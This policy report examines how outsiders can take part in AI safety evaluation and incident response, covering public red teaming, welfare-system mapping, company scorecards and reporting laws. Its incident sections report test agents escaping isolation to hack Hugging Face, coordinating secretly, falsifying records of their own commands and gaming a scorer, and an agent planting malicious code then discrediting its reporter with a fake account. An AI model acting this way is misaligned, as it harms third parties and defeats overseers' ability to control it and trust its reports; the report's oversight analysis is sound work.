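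The objections about expertise and secrecy are good reasons to keep most people away from dangerous tests, but much weaker reasons to exclude them from deciding what the tests are for.

### Choosing risks and thresholds

One reply to these objections is the hourglass arrangement, in which communities help choose the risks and thresholds and specialists run the tests. Stelling and colleagues describe a sequence that makes this division possible. A developer first states its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. It then sets thresholds and safeguards to stay within that limit, and pauses if the safeguards aren't good enough.

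Choosing a risk tolerance comes first, and it is mostly a judgment about values. All 12 companies assessed scored below 25% for defining theirs, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying what would count. A company that never states a limit still sets one through the safeguards it decides to buy, but an unstated limit is hard for outsiders to challenge.

An invented example shows what communities could add. A health service has to choose between two agents that check prescriptions. The first would make 200 harmful errors a year, spread evenly among patients. The second would make 100, but 60 of them would affect the 10% of patients who don't speak the country's main language.

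| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors among patients who speak the main language | 180 | 40 |
| Harmful errors among patients who don't | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 200 | 100 |

The second agent halves the total number of errors but triples errors among the smaller group, patients who need an interpreter. Engineers can estimate both figures, but their training does not equip them to judge which agent is better. Patients might reject both agents, or accept the second only if a pharmacist checks every prescription for people who need an interpreter. If nobody had asked the patients, the engineers might have measured only the total.

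Thresholds for catastrophic risk are harder to discuss because nobody has reliable numbers. A panel cannot usefully choose between a one-in-a-million and a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster if no test can tell the two apart. It can still decide how strong the evidence of safety must be, and whether a developer should have to prove its system is safe before release. It could also say which benefits would justify a risk, and who should pay if that judgment is wrong.

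Specialists would still have a lot of influence, since they would prepare the options and explain the evidence. A panel that heard only from a developer's own scientists might approve whatever those scientists preferred. It should be able to call experts who disagree with one another, and to learn afterwards whether the developer kept to the limit. This division of work answers the objections about expertise and secrecy fairly well if the panel has those powers. Otherwise, the panel would only be consulted, and the developer could ignore its advice.

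### Public red teaming

Members of the public have tested models in some exercises. The best known took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, where about 2,200 people each had 50 minutes to try to make language models misbehave. The organisers supplied eight models from different developers and 21 tasks, which included getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, state false information or produce a discriminatory answer.

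The participants held more than 17,000 conversations with the models. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped to organise the event, reported in 2024 that many of the successful methods, such as asking a model to write a story or play a role, were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. Some people got biased answers without trying to. This is useful because developers often design safeguards with a determined attacker in mind.

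A later exercise shows what local knowledge can add. In late 2024, Singapore's government and Humane Intelligence brought together more than 50 specialists in language, culture and society from nine Asian countries. They tried to elicit stereotypes from four models, in English and in their own languages, and most of the successful attempts were in the regional languages. A test team in California could have translated its English questions, but might not have known which local stereotypes to look for.

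Neither exercise can show how often a model fails in daily use, because participants were trying to make it fail and chose their own approaches. The organisers picked the tasks at DEF CON, and visitors to a hacker conference are not representative of the public. Both events also tested chatbots that are now old. An agent that works for hours with access to files and accounts needs a much longer test, and letting thousands of strangers attack one would require a carefully isolated copy.

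Public red teaming is good for finding problems that specialists can then measure. It suits discrimination, misinformation and harmful advice, where participants can recognise a bad answer. It is a poor way to test whether a model will help with biological weapons, because most participants couldn't tell whether an answer was correct, and a correct one would be dangerous for them to have.

### Mapping a welfare system in the Netherlands

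De Troya and colleagues tried a less technical form of participation. They studied Avola, software that helps staff in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies written legal rules and is far simpler than a frontier model, but the researchers wanted to know what outsiders could add to a safety analysis of the wider system around it, including the staff and the complaints procedure.

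Eight people took part in the study. Four worked for the city, two for its ombudsman (a public office that handles citizens' complaints) and two for civil society organisations. Six came to the main mapping workshops, three-hour sessions that the researchers held separately for city staff and outsiders. The researchers handed out a large printed map of the system, which they had based mainly on the city's public register of algorithms. Participants spent 40 minutes working alone to add to the map, with 11 questions to guide them, and another 40 minutes comparing their additions.

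The groups noticed different things:

- Civil society staff added ways to complain that the register had left out, such as the data protection authority and the courts. They asked who had taken part in the city's risk assessments and whether these still applied to the current version of the software.
- City staff filled in the politics, including which officials commissioned Avola and who could approve or reject it.
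- The ombudsman's staff added the least. They cared more about what happened to citizens than about how the system worked, and one observed that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

The researchers combined the maps to work out how harm could occur. An ombudsman's employee had pointed out that a citizen's data might be out of date. In the resulting scenario, Avola gives a wrong recommendation, a caseworker trusts it because Avola seems only to apply the law, and a person who qualifies for benefits gets none. She complains, but the city treats her complaint as a single case and nobody compares it with others, so the developer never corrects the fault.

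De Troya and colleagues say they could not have found these hazards from the public register alone. That is believable, but the register gave few details, so it is a weak comparison. They did not compare their results with those of safety engineers who had full access but no outside participants. Access to documents mattered as much as the mix of people for one of the most worrying discoveries, which came from a risk assessment that city staff showed the researchers but had not published in the register. In it, the city said errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

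No welfare claimant took part either. The researchers chose intermediaries, who know how to question a public body on citizens' behalf. That was sensible for a technical workshop, but the ombudsman's staff thought such maps could not convey people's experiences. To learn how a mistaken refusal affects someone, the researchers would have had to ask a claimant, perhaps in an interview instead of a three-hour exercise about control structures.

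A similar workshop could help before a company deploys a frontier agent in a hospital or benefits office. It needs no access to the model, reveals little that would help an attacker and takes an afternoon. It would be less useful for a model's general release, because there is no single workplace to map.

### Scoring companies

Civil society organisations can pressure developers by comparing them publicly. Stelling and colleagues, working at the non-profit SaferAI, scored each of the 12 companies on 65 criteria and published the reasons for all 780 judgments. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies with low scores cannot easily claim that nobody could do better.

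This kind of scoring can influence companies by showing that a rival has committed to a measure, which undermines the claim that it is impractical. A poor score may put off recruits or interest a regulator, and repeated scoring makes it easier to notice when a company weakens a promise. However, SaferAI scored what companies had written, not what they did. Its criteria also come from a risk management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was one of the scorers, so companies with another view of good practice may dispute them.

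The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers more, with 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, news reports, test results and a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Current harms | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
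|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey also received the five highest grades. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's grade, because it fills gaps in the evidence and completing the survey is itself one of the indicators. A low grade can therefore mean that a company is careless, secretive or both. The institute admits that it often cannot distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

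Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of an A and an F. Small gaps, such as the one between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, mean very little. The institute's own reviewers did the scoring, but it also used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for safety frameworks, so agreement between the two organisations about those frameworks is not fully independent confirmation.

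The institute campaigns as well as grading companies. One of its indicators records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be safe and controllable. A reader who opposes such a ban would not count refusing to endorse the statement as a safety failing. The indicator is one of 37, and the institute is open about it, but it would be clearer to score safety practices and political positions separately.

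The index is also weak on the harms that communities know best. It relies heavily on standard tests to measure current harms, although it has added an indicator on serious incidents and how companies respond. The institute acknowledges that this approach misses much of the psychological harm, the effects on education and the environmental harm, and probably understates the total. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads a youth organisation, but most of the panel are academics. The institute could ask users' groups, unions and injured people to help choose the indicators for current harms without asking them to grade technical work.

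The evidence that public safety grades change companies' behaviour is mixed. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, but approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe may also have prompted it to publish. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if they approached their danger limits. Public scoring did not prevent this, but it made the changes easier for journalists and legislators to see.

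### Should some organisations refuse to take part?

Some campaigners want frontier development to stop, which raises the question of whether they should help to evaluate it. The signatories of the moratorium statement, published on 29 September 2026, work on subjects that include digital rights, labour, racial justice and the environment. They want governments to ban the development, financing and sale of frontier models immediately and to negotiate a binding international agreement. They also ask companies to stop immediately and investors to withhold money.

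Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian organisation that signed the statement, reproduces five conditions for ending the halt. Companies would have to submit advanced models to independent assessment before release and disclose serious incidents and failed tests. They would have continuing duties to prevent harm to people and the environment, and their executives would face civil and criminal liability. Governments would have to prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control and strictly limit AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

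A campaigner could go further and argue that joining an evaluation lends legitimacy to work that should not continue. If a respected patients' group spends a week testing a model, the developer can mention the group in its announcement whatever the group found, and the public may assume that the group approved. The Dutch study offers some support for this worry. The city's register recorded that officials had carried out two risk assessments but did not include their conclusions, and de Troya and colleagues warn that such entries may give people a false sense of security.

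The signatories do not make this argument in their conditions. They want independent assessment and insist that companies cooperate with the assessors, but they reject letting companies continue in the meantime. Their proposal would create work for evaluators, because the ban covers models with the potential to cause severe or widespread harm, and somebody would have to test borderline models to find out whether it applied. Assessors would also need practice before they could certify anything, so a complete boycott of evaluation could make the signatories' own conditions harder to meet.

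The argument that taking part lends a developer legitimacy is strongest when the developer has already chosen a release date, controls what participants can publish and has no duty to reply to them. A group that accepts those terms lets the developer use its name and may get nothing in return. Before agreeing, it should ask for the right to publish its findings, to state that taking part does not mean approval, and to leave and explain why. If the developer refuses, the group can still test the public version of the model, collect reports from people the model has harmed, or campaign.

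Organisations can make different choices. One can test a model while another calls for its withdrawal, and the second can use the first's findings. This works only if the testers publish their results and neither group claims to speak for people it has not asked.

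## Who outside the developer should act when an incident happens?

An incident can involve people who never agreed to take part in an evaluation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Later that month, an agent that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project. Neither target was part of the tests, and in both cases outsiders blocked the attack on their own systems.

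### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but some got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face. These agents seem to have been trying to learn how an automated scorer would mark their work, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

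| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Staff trace it to the tests and let them continue. |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software service. It rebuilds the service, tells the service's maker, JFrog, about the flaw and resumes testing. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and cuts them off. |
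| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its data. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests. |
| 20 July | The two companies compare notes and realise they are investigating the same incident. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |
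| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish separate reports. |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems. Its monitoring software uses a language model to separate real threats from daily noise, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The attacking agents spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

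OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI says in its technical report that its incident response leaders did not realise in early July that the agents were communicating with one another, or how much this mattered. It also says the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. METR's inquiry did not cover safeguards, so it neither supports nor contradicts this claim.

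An operator that detects an attack may be unable to tell where it came from. OpenAI learned of its own role almost by chance. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. If the companies had exchanged such clues when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, they might have connected the attack to OpenAI up to three days sooner, though it isn't clear when Hugging Face found the server name.

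### Two responders nobody had planned for

In the second attack, between 25 and 28 July, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to myNetwork, an open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters off.

SC Media reports that Sinan Can Demir warned the project's maintainer about the code. The agent then tried to hide what it had done and used a second account to discredit Demir, but the maintainer still refused the code. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) reports that the institute catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in its tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and considered this the most serious.

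Demir recognised the danger, and the maintainer had the authority to reject the code. Those were the two things that mattered most, but no incident plan would have listed either person. The incident also shows that even a well-staffed public evaluator can cause harm. Any evaluator that gives agents internet access should therefore publish an emergency contact and be able to stop its tests at any hour, as a developer should.

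Organisations that receive warnings from strangers also need to consider that some of those strangers may be AI agents impersonating people. An agent that can invent a colleague to attack Demir's credibility could also send a false alarm or falsely report that a problem has been fixed. Recipients should check the evidence attached to a warning, such as the suspicious code, and not rely on how many accounts support it. A maintainer working alone may need help with this, which a code-hosting platform or response team could provide.

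### Who may report an incident

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. Police usually look for a culprit, while a safety authority needs to know which model was involved and whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. Laws in California and the European Union require developers to report some incidents to such an authority.

| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
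| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, and members of the public may | For developers, 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | The company that provides the model must tell the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay", which the EU's voluntary code of practice interprets as 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

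SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such deception.

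The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so only the fourth category in California's reporting rules could plausibly apply. Agents experimented with falsifying records of their own actions, which might qualify. But OpenAI could argue that this happened during a test, and its critics could reply that the test was for hacking, not deception. An attack serious enough to involve the police may therefore fall outside the rules.

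The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But the reporting duty applies to models on the EU market, so it is less clear whether it covers an internal prototype. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, deployers of those systems, which include some that screen job applicants, will also have to tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents. Members of the public can complain to a national authority about suspected breaches of the Act, but this is not a channel for reporting incidents.

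California's channel for public incident reports is an advance, because the first person to see the harm may have no link to the developer. It has two weaknesses. First, a report must explain why the incident qualifies, which an outsider often cannot know. On 16 July, for example, Hugging Face could not say which model had attacked it. Second, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Legislators could fix both by letting the public describe what they saw, leaving officials to classify it, and requiring a reply. California's proposed 48-hour deadline would bring in developers' reports sooner but would not fix either weakness.

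In 2024, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a hybrid incident-reporting system with three channels. Organisations would have to report certain incidents through a mandatory channel. A voluntary channel with clear guidelines would encourage people and groups to report other incidents. A citizen channel would take reports from the public, journalists and watchdog organisations.

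The three channels would have caught different parts of the July events. A mandatory rule could have required OpenAI to report that its agents had taken control of an internal service. Hugging Face could have reported voluntarily before it knew the cause, and Demir could have used the citizen channel. These reports are only useful if somebody puts them together, so all three channels should lead to the same office. Reports of flaws that have not yet caused harm can go to a separate office, but the two offices should be able to exchange files.

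The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that most lack stable arrangements for reporting incidents. It also found marked gaps in cross-border information exchange and exercises. The assessment covers whether arrangements exist, not whether anyone uses them, so the real situation could be worse.

### Containing the damage

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but it could not turn them off. They kept working inside OpenAI, and on 19 July they were still gaining control of more of its research systems. OpenAI then began stopping the tests. By 25 July, it had halted all training and use of the research model.

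Cloud companies can help stop and investigate an attack that uses their services. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud platform, as a base. They also stored files in a user's account at a company that OpenAI does not name. Modal says that the agents did not compromise the platform itself. A cloud company can preserve the records and suspend the account, which cuts off the attack without anyone having to identify the model. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that it reconstructed about 17,600 actions by combining its own records with logs from a computing environment that the agents had used.

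There was no deployer in this incident because OpenAI was running the models itself. If an agent in a customer's product causes the harm, the deployer should act first. It can switch the agent off, go back to a manual process and tell the developer exactly what the agent was doing. A developer cannot safely do all of this from a distance. For example, blocking a model that a pharmacy relied on to check prescriptions might create a second danger.

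Other AI developers can also help or hinder containment. When Hugging Face sent records of the attack to commercial models for analysis, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving its systems. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material.

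Few victims could do what Hugging Face did. A hospital, for example, may have neither the computers to run a large model nor staff who know how. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its trusted-access programme for cyber defence, but a victim needs such access before or during an attack. Developers could approve response teams in advance, so that a hospital could call a team that already has working tools.

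### Warning people who may be next

Hugging Face warned its users on 16 July, while it was still investigating what the agents had reached. It advised them to replace their access tokens, the keys that let software into an account, and to check for unusual activity. It also promised to contact affected customers directly. Hugging Face was right to warn users before it finished investigating, because replacing a token takes only a few minutes and waiting for certainty could have done users much more harm.

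Hugging Face later said that the only customer content the agents had accessed was answers to cybersecurity challenges in five datasets, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. The agents had also downloaded four of the company's private code repositories.

A company can reach its own customers, but it may not know who else is exposed. Computer emergency response teams, which many governments, universities and industries maintain, can warn organisations that have never heard of the victim. ThaiCERT relayed the news in *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) on 21 July, five days after the disclosure. That is slow for an attack in which the agents spread in a weekend. A team that received technical details privately before the announcement could warn hospitals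 and banks the same day.

Response teams could also match reports from different companies. On 17 July, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had told the other enough to connect their investigations. If both had sent suspicious account and server names to one trusted team, the team could have spotted the overlap without either company telling the other more than it wanted to. National teams know how to do this for ordinary cyberattacks. They would need extra expertise for incidents in which an agent manipulates people or gives dangerous advice, because those may leave no trace on a network.

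OpenAI's decision not to name one of the companies involved is harder to assess. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to that company beyond the misuse of one user's account, so naming it might have caused needless alarm. But the company's other customers cannot tell whether they should check their own accounts. A response team that knew the name could have checked privately whether anyone else needed a warning.

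### The METR and Redwood inquiry

OpenAI and METR agreed on 29 July to an independent investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked on it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but returned twice at its invitation, spending six days there in all. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI suggested the last question. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

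Within those limits, the investigators learned that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI supplied roughly 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. The return visits made the report much stronger. On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third, they received a much fuller set, and they traced a random sample of messages back to individual agents to check that the set was nearly complete.

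Three people could not read so much material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports that one agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also reports that the agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying, so they may have made its conduct sound more innocent than it was.

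GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack, although it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. METR did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had lied. Investigators of future incidents should use at least one model from another developer and compare the results. They also need to read a sample of the records themselves, since models from different developers may share weaknesses.

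The records were not fully reliable. In at least 7% of them, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. The cases the investigators found were small and easy to spot. They found no sign that an agent had successfully erased evidence, but more skilful tampering might have left no trace. They also couldn't query the research model or search OpenAI's systems directly, and they relied on OpenAI's word that it had not edited the records.

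OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. It also limited direct quotes from the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR states that, except where the report says so, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to its conclusions. That assurance is valuable, but METR also admits that it worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its findings. Readers can believe it and still conclude that investigators shouldn't have to consider whether other companies will give them access.

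METR had itself argued for a broader investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to examine whether particular training runs had caused the misconduct and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and suggested narrower inquiries to establish basic facts sooner. The August inquiry was of this narrower kind.

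### Would an accident investigation board do better?

A commenter on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators for the terms of the investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have "NTSB-level access" and editorial independence, which lawmakers might have to require for sufficiently severe incidents.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes and other transport accidents. Its own staff lead its investigations, and it can demand evidence. Under its party system, it may let organisations take part if their employees, activities or products were involved in the accident and they can supply qualified technical staff. After an air crash, these might include the airline, the aircraft's manufacturer and the pilots' union. The parties help collect facts and can propose conclusions,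 but the NTSB alone decides the probable cause.

NTSB rules bar anyone who holds a legal position, or who represents claimants or insurers, from representing a party to an investigation. Courts also cannot admit the NTSB's report on the cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. These restrictions are meant to keep the investigation of causes separate from disputes over who pays.

Under these rules, OpenAI, Hugging Face, JFrog and Modal could have sent engineers to a joint investigation. Hugging Face's engineers could have compared their records with OpenAI's at the start. METR could not have been a party because none of its products or staff were involved, but the board could have hired it.

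The rule is worth copying for two reasons. Only the companies involved understand some of their systems. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the data had been assembled. Engineers may also speak more openly if nobody present is preparing a lawsuit. Legal work and investigation overlapped in OpenAI's own response, where the experts it retained to assist its lawyers included the security company CrowdStrike.

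The case against the rule is that the developer also has money at stake. It may face lawsuits, lose customers or have to delay a product, and its engineers know this even if its lawyers take no part. In aviation, an airline has reason to challenge a manufacturer that blames the pilots, and the NTSB can take possession of the wreckage. After an AI incident, most of the evidence may be on the developer's computers, and the other parties may not know enough to contradict its account.

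The rule could also exclude useful evidence. A patient whose chatbot encouraged her to harm herself may have the only full copy of the conversation. If she has hired a lawyer, the lawyer could not sit with the investigators. An insurer may also have records from similar losses at other companies.

Investigators can interview injured people and collect insurers' records without making either group a party to the investigation or putting claimants' lawyers on the technical team. Under American law, the NTSB briefs the families of air crash victims before it briefs the public, and the families may attend its public hearings. An AI board could go further by letting injured people submit questions and requiring investigators to answer them in the final report.

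An AI board should therefore keep the rule that excludes claimants and insurers, but limit the developer more strictly. It would need the power to copy records before the developer or its agents could alter them, and to interview staff without managers present. It should also admit a technical party whose interests differ from the developer's, such as the operator of the damaged system. When the victim has no engineers, the board could appoint an independent specialist instead.

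A board also has practical limits. Major air accident investigations often take a year or more, and a developer may replace a model several times in that period. The NTSB partly makes up for the delay by publishing early facts, usually within about 30 days. AI incidents may also be far more numerous than plane crashes, so a board would have to choose the most serious or revealing ones, using criteria broader than injuries, which would have excluded the Hugging Face attack.

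### Repair and compensation

Hugging Face closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials, but only OpenAI could change how it trained and contained its models. An affected operator can judge whether its own service works again, but not whether the developer has removed the cause. The operator should be able to ask an independent evaluator to test the repair, which METR's agreement did not allow.

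Someone also has to pay for the response to an incident. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the incident was likely to raise questions about liability, and that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. A lack of malice matters in a criminal case, but it doesn't reduce the cost of the response, which can include a week of engineers' time.

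Hugging Face is a well-known company that OpenAI wanted to stay on good terms with. A volunteer maintainer or injured patient has much less bargaining power, and may need help from a civil society organisation, a public legal service or an insurer. People who are harmed should also have a say in what counts as a remedy, since a patient may care more about having her medical record corrected than about a small payment.

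### Incident databases and a registry

Incident databases help people who were not involved in an incident learn from it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that records AI incidents and hazards. Its entry *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) includes a short AI-generated summary and an explanation of the event's classification. The entry is dated 20 July, the day before OpenAI announced its role, and describes the attacker only as an autonomous AI agent. Such an entry helps researchers count incidents and find similar ones, but it lacks the detail needed to repair a safeguard.

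In October 2026, scientists wrote a letter asking for an incident registry. A registry would add most to existing databases if developers had to report details that journalists cannot get, including the model involved, the safeguards in place, the cause and what the developer changed. Someone would also have to update the entries as investigators learned more.

Near misses would be especially valuable to record in a registry. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May and took control of an internal service in June. They also used exposed credentials to create pages on Hugging Face's platform on 26 May, although OpenAI sees no link between this and the July attack. The public learned the details only in August. If OpenAI had recorded what it knew in a registry by early July, other developers could have checked their own tests for similar behaviour, and Hugging Face might have watched more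 closely for agents. These steps might not have prevented the attack, particularly as OpenAI itself underestimated the warnings.

A public registry should leave out working attack methods and the names of injured people, though response teams and vetted researchers could see more detail than the public. The registry would also need staff who can tell a serious report from a mistaken or malicious one, and enough authority to make a developer correct an incomplete entry.

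### Agreeing who does what beforehand

Much of the delay in July came from people working out during the emergency whom to tell and what to stop. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how organisations should work together when prevention fails. The policies cover what a developer will do if its model reaches a dangerous capability, but rarely what a cloud company or a hospital should expect from the developer or do itself.

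Mengesha considers crisis preparation a collective action problem. Everybody benefits when organisations are ready for a crisis, but each organisation has to pay for its own preparation and so has a reason to leave the work to others. The problem is worse when companies don't know how others will respond, because they have less reason to believe that their own efforts will help.

As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. It would record plans for incidents that have not happened, unlike the registry that the scientists requested. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a developer's control. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts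 between the plans, and drills and real incidents would help improve the scenarios.

The proposal borrows from public health and nuclear safety. International health rules require countries to notify the World Health Organization of certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a common scale for nuclear incidents, so officials do not have to argue about terms during an emergency. AI has no equally settled vocabulary. OpenAI's staff treated the alert on 27 June as a problem within a test. With a shared scale, they might have recognized that agents probing a network they were not supposed to attack called for a halt.

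A company might also write a plan and not follow it. Mengesha suggests that companies with good plans could get benefits such as easier access to public computing resources, and that companies could post a bond, which they would forfeit if they failed to act on their own triggers. These incentives would help only if the authority could tell that a trigger had occurred, and in early July it would have depended on OpenAI to report that. The idea is also untested for AI, and Mengesha argues for it by comparison with other industries.

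The registry would also lack plans from civil society, which Mengesha lists among the relevant actors but not among those who would file. The maintainer of a small open-source project would be unlikely to file one either. It would be unreasonable to ask volunteers to prepare for every developer's failures. GitHub and similar platforms could file plans for them, naming a contact who could freeze a suspicious account at a maintainer's request. A drill could then start with someone like Demir sending a warning on a Saturday night to a person who has never heard of the registry.

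## How do laws and proposals differ on whom they include?

Most outsiders who help with safety evaluation or incident response either work with a developer that gives them access or test systems and send warnings on their own initiative. Several laws and proposals would give some of them an official role, mainly expert evaluators whom a public authority would appoint, license or register. Members of the public can usually comment or complain.

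### Which measures are law in December 2026?

The EU AI Act is law, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Code of Practice that accompanies those rules is voluntary. A developer can sign the Code to help show that it complies with the Act, or show this another way.

California has two new laws on outside assessment. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' bill tracker, *SB 813* (2026). It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to select and regulate independent verification organisations (IVOs). The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) says the agency must certify them by 1 January 2028. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Neither scheme is running yet. Governor Gavin Newsom has tried to speed them up by ordering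 the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and to finish key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

Newsom's order also asked for recommendations for further laws. The Government Operations Agency made them in the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) names the experts as Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI and legal design at Johns Hopkins; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who once advised the US AI Safety Institute. News stories often credit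 the recommendations to this panel alone.

The report is dated 16 November and has no legal force. From 7 December, California's legislators could introduce bills based on it, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra says he will start work with them in January.

Illinois has enacted SB 315, which Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as similar to California's SB 53. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state.

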